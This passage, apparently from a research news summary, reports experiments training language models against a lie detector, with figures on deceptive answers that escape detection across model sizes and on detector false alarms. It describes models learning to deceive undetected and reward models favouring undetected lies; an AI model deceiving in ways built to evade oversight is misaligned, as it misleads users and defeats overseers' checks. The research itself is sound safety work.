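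Larger models had slightly better lie detectors, but larger reward models were also better at learning the cheap judge's preference for undetected lies. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the net effect of size was favourable, and the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 14% in the 405-billion-parameter one. This trend was robust only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. A very accurate detector leaves few undetected lies in the training data, so the reward model has little chance to learn what they look like.

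The improvement came only partly from better oversight. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that larger models were less deceptive before the reinforcement learning began, which offset their reward models' stronger preference for undetected lies. The result for the largest model comes from a single run.

A detector can easily catch 99% of lies if it is allowed to flag honest answers too. In the 2025 study, letting the detector flag up to a quarter of honest answers raised the share of lies it caught from 35% to 99.8%. In the new study, false alarms were rare when the detector had trained on the same kind of data it was checking. When a detector was trained on a different dataset and set to catch 90% of lies, it flagged more than 30% of honest answers from Qwen models, and the expensive judge would have to check each one. Rejecting every flagged answer without using the judge left about as little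 undetected deception as having the judge check them.

All the lies in these experiments were about facts given in the conversation, and none of the models reasoned at length before answering. Long reasoning might make deception harder for such a detector to find.
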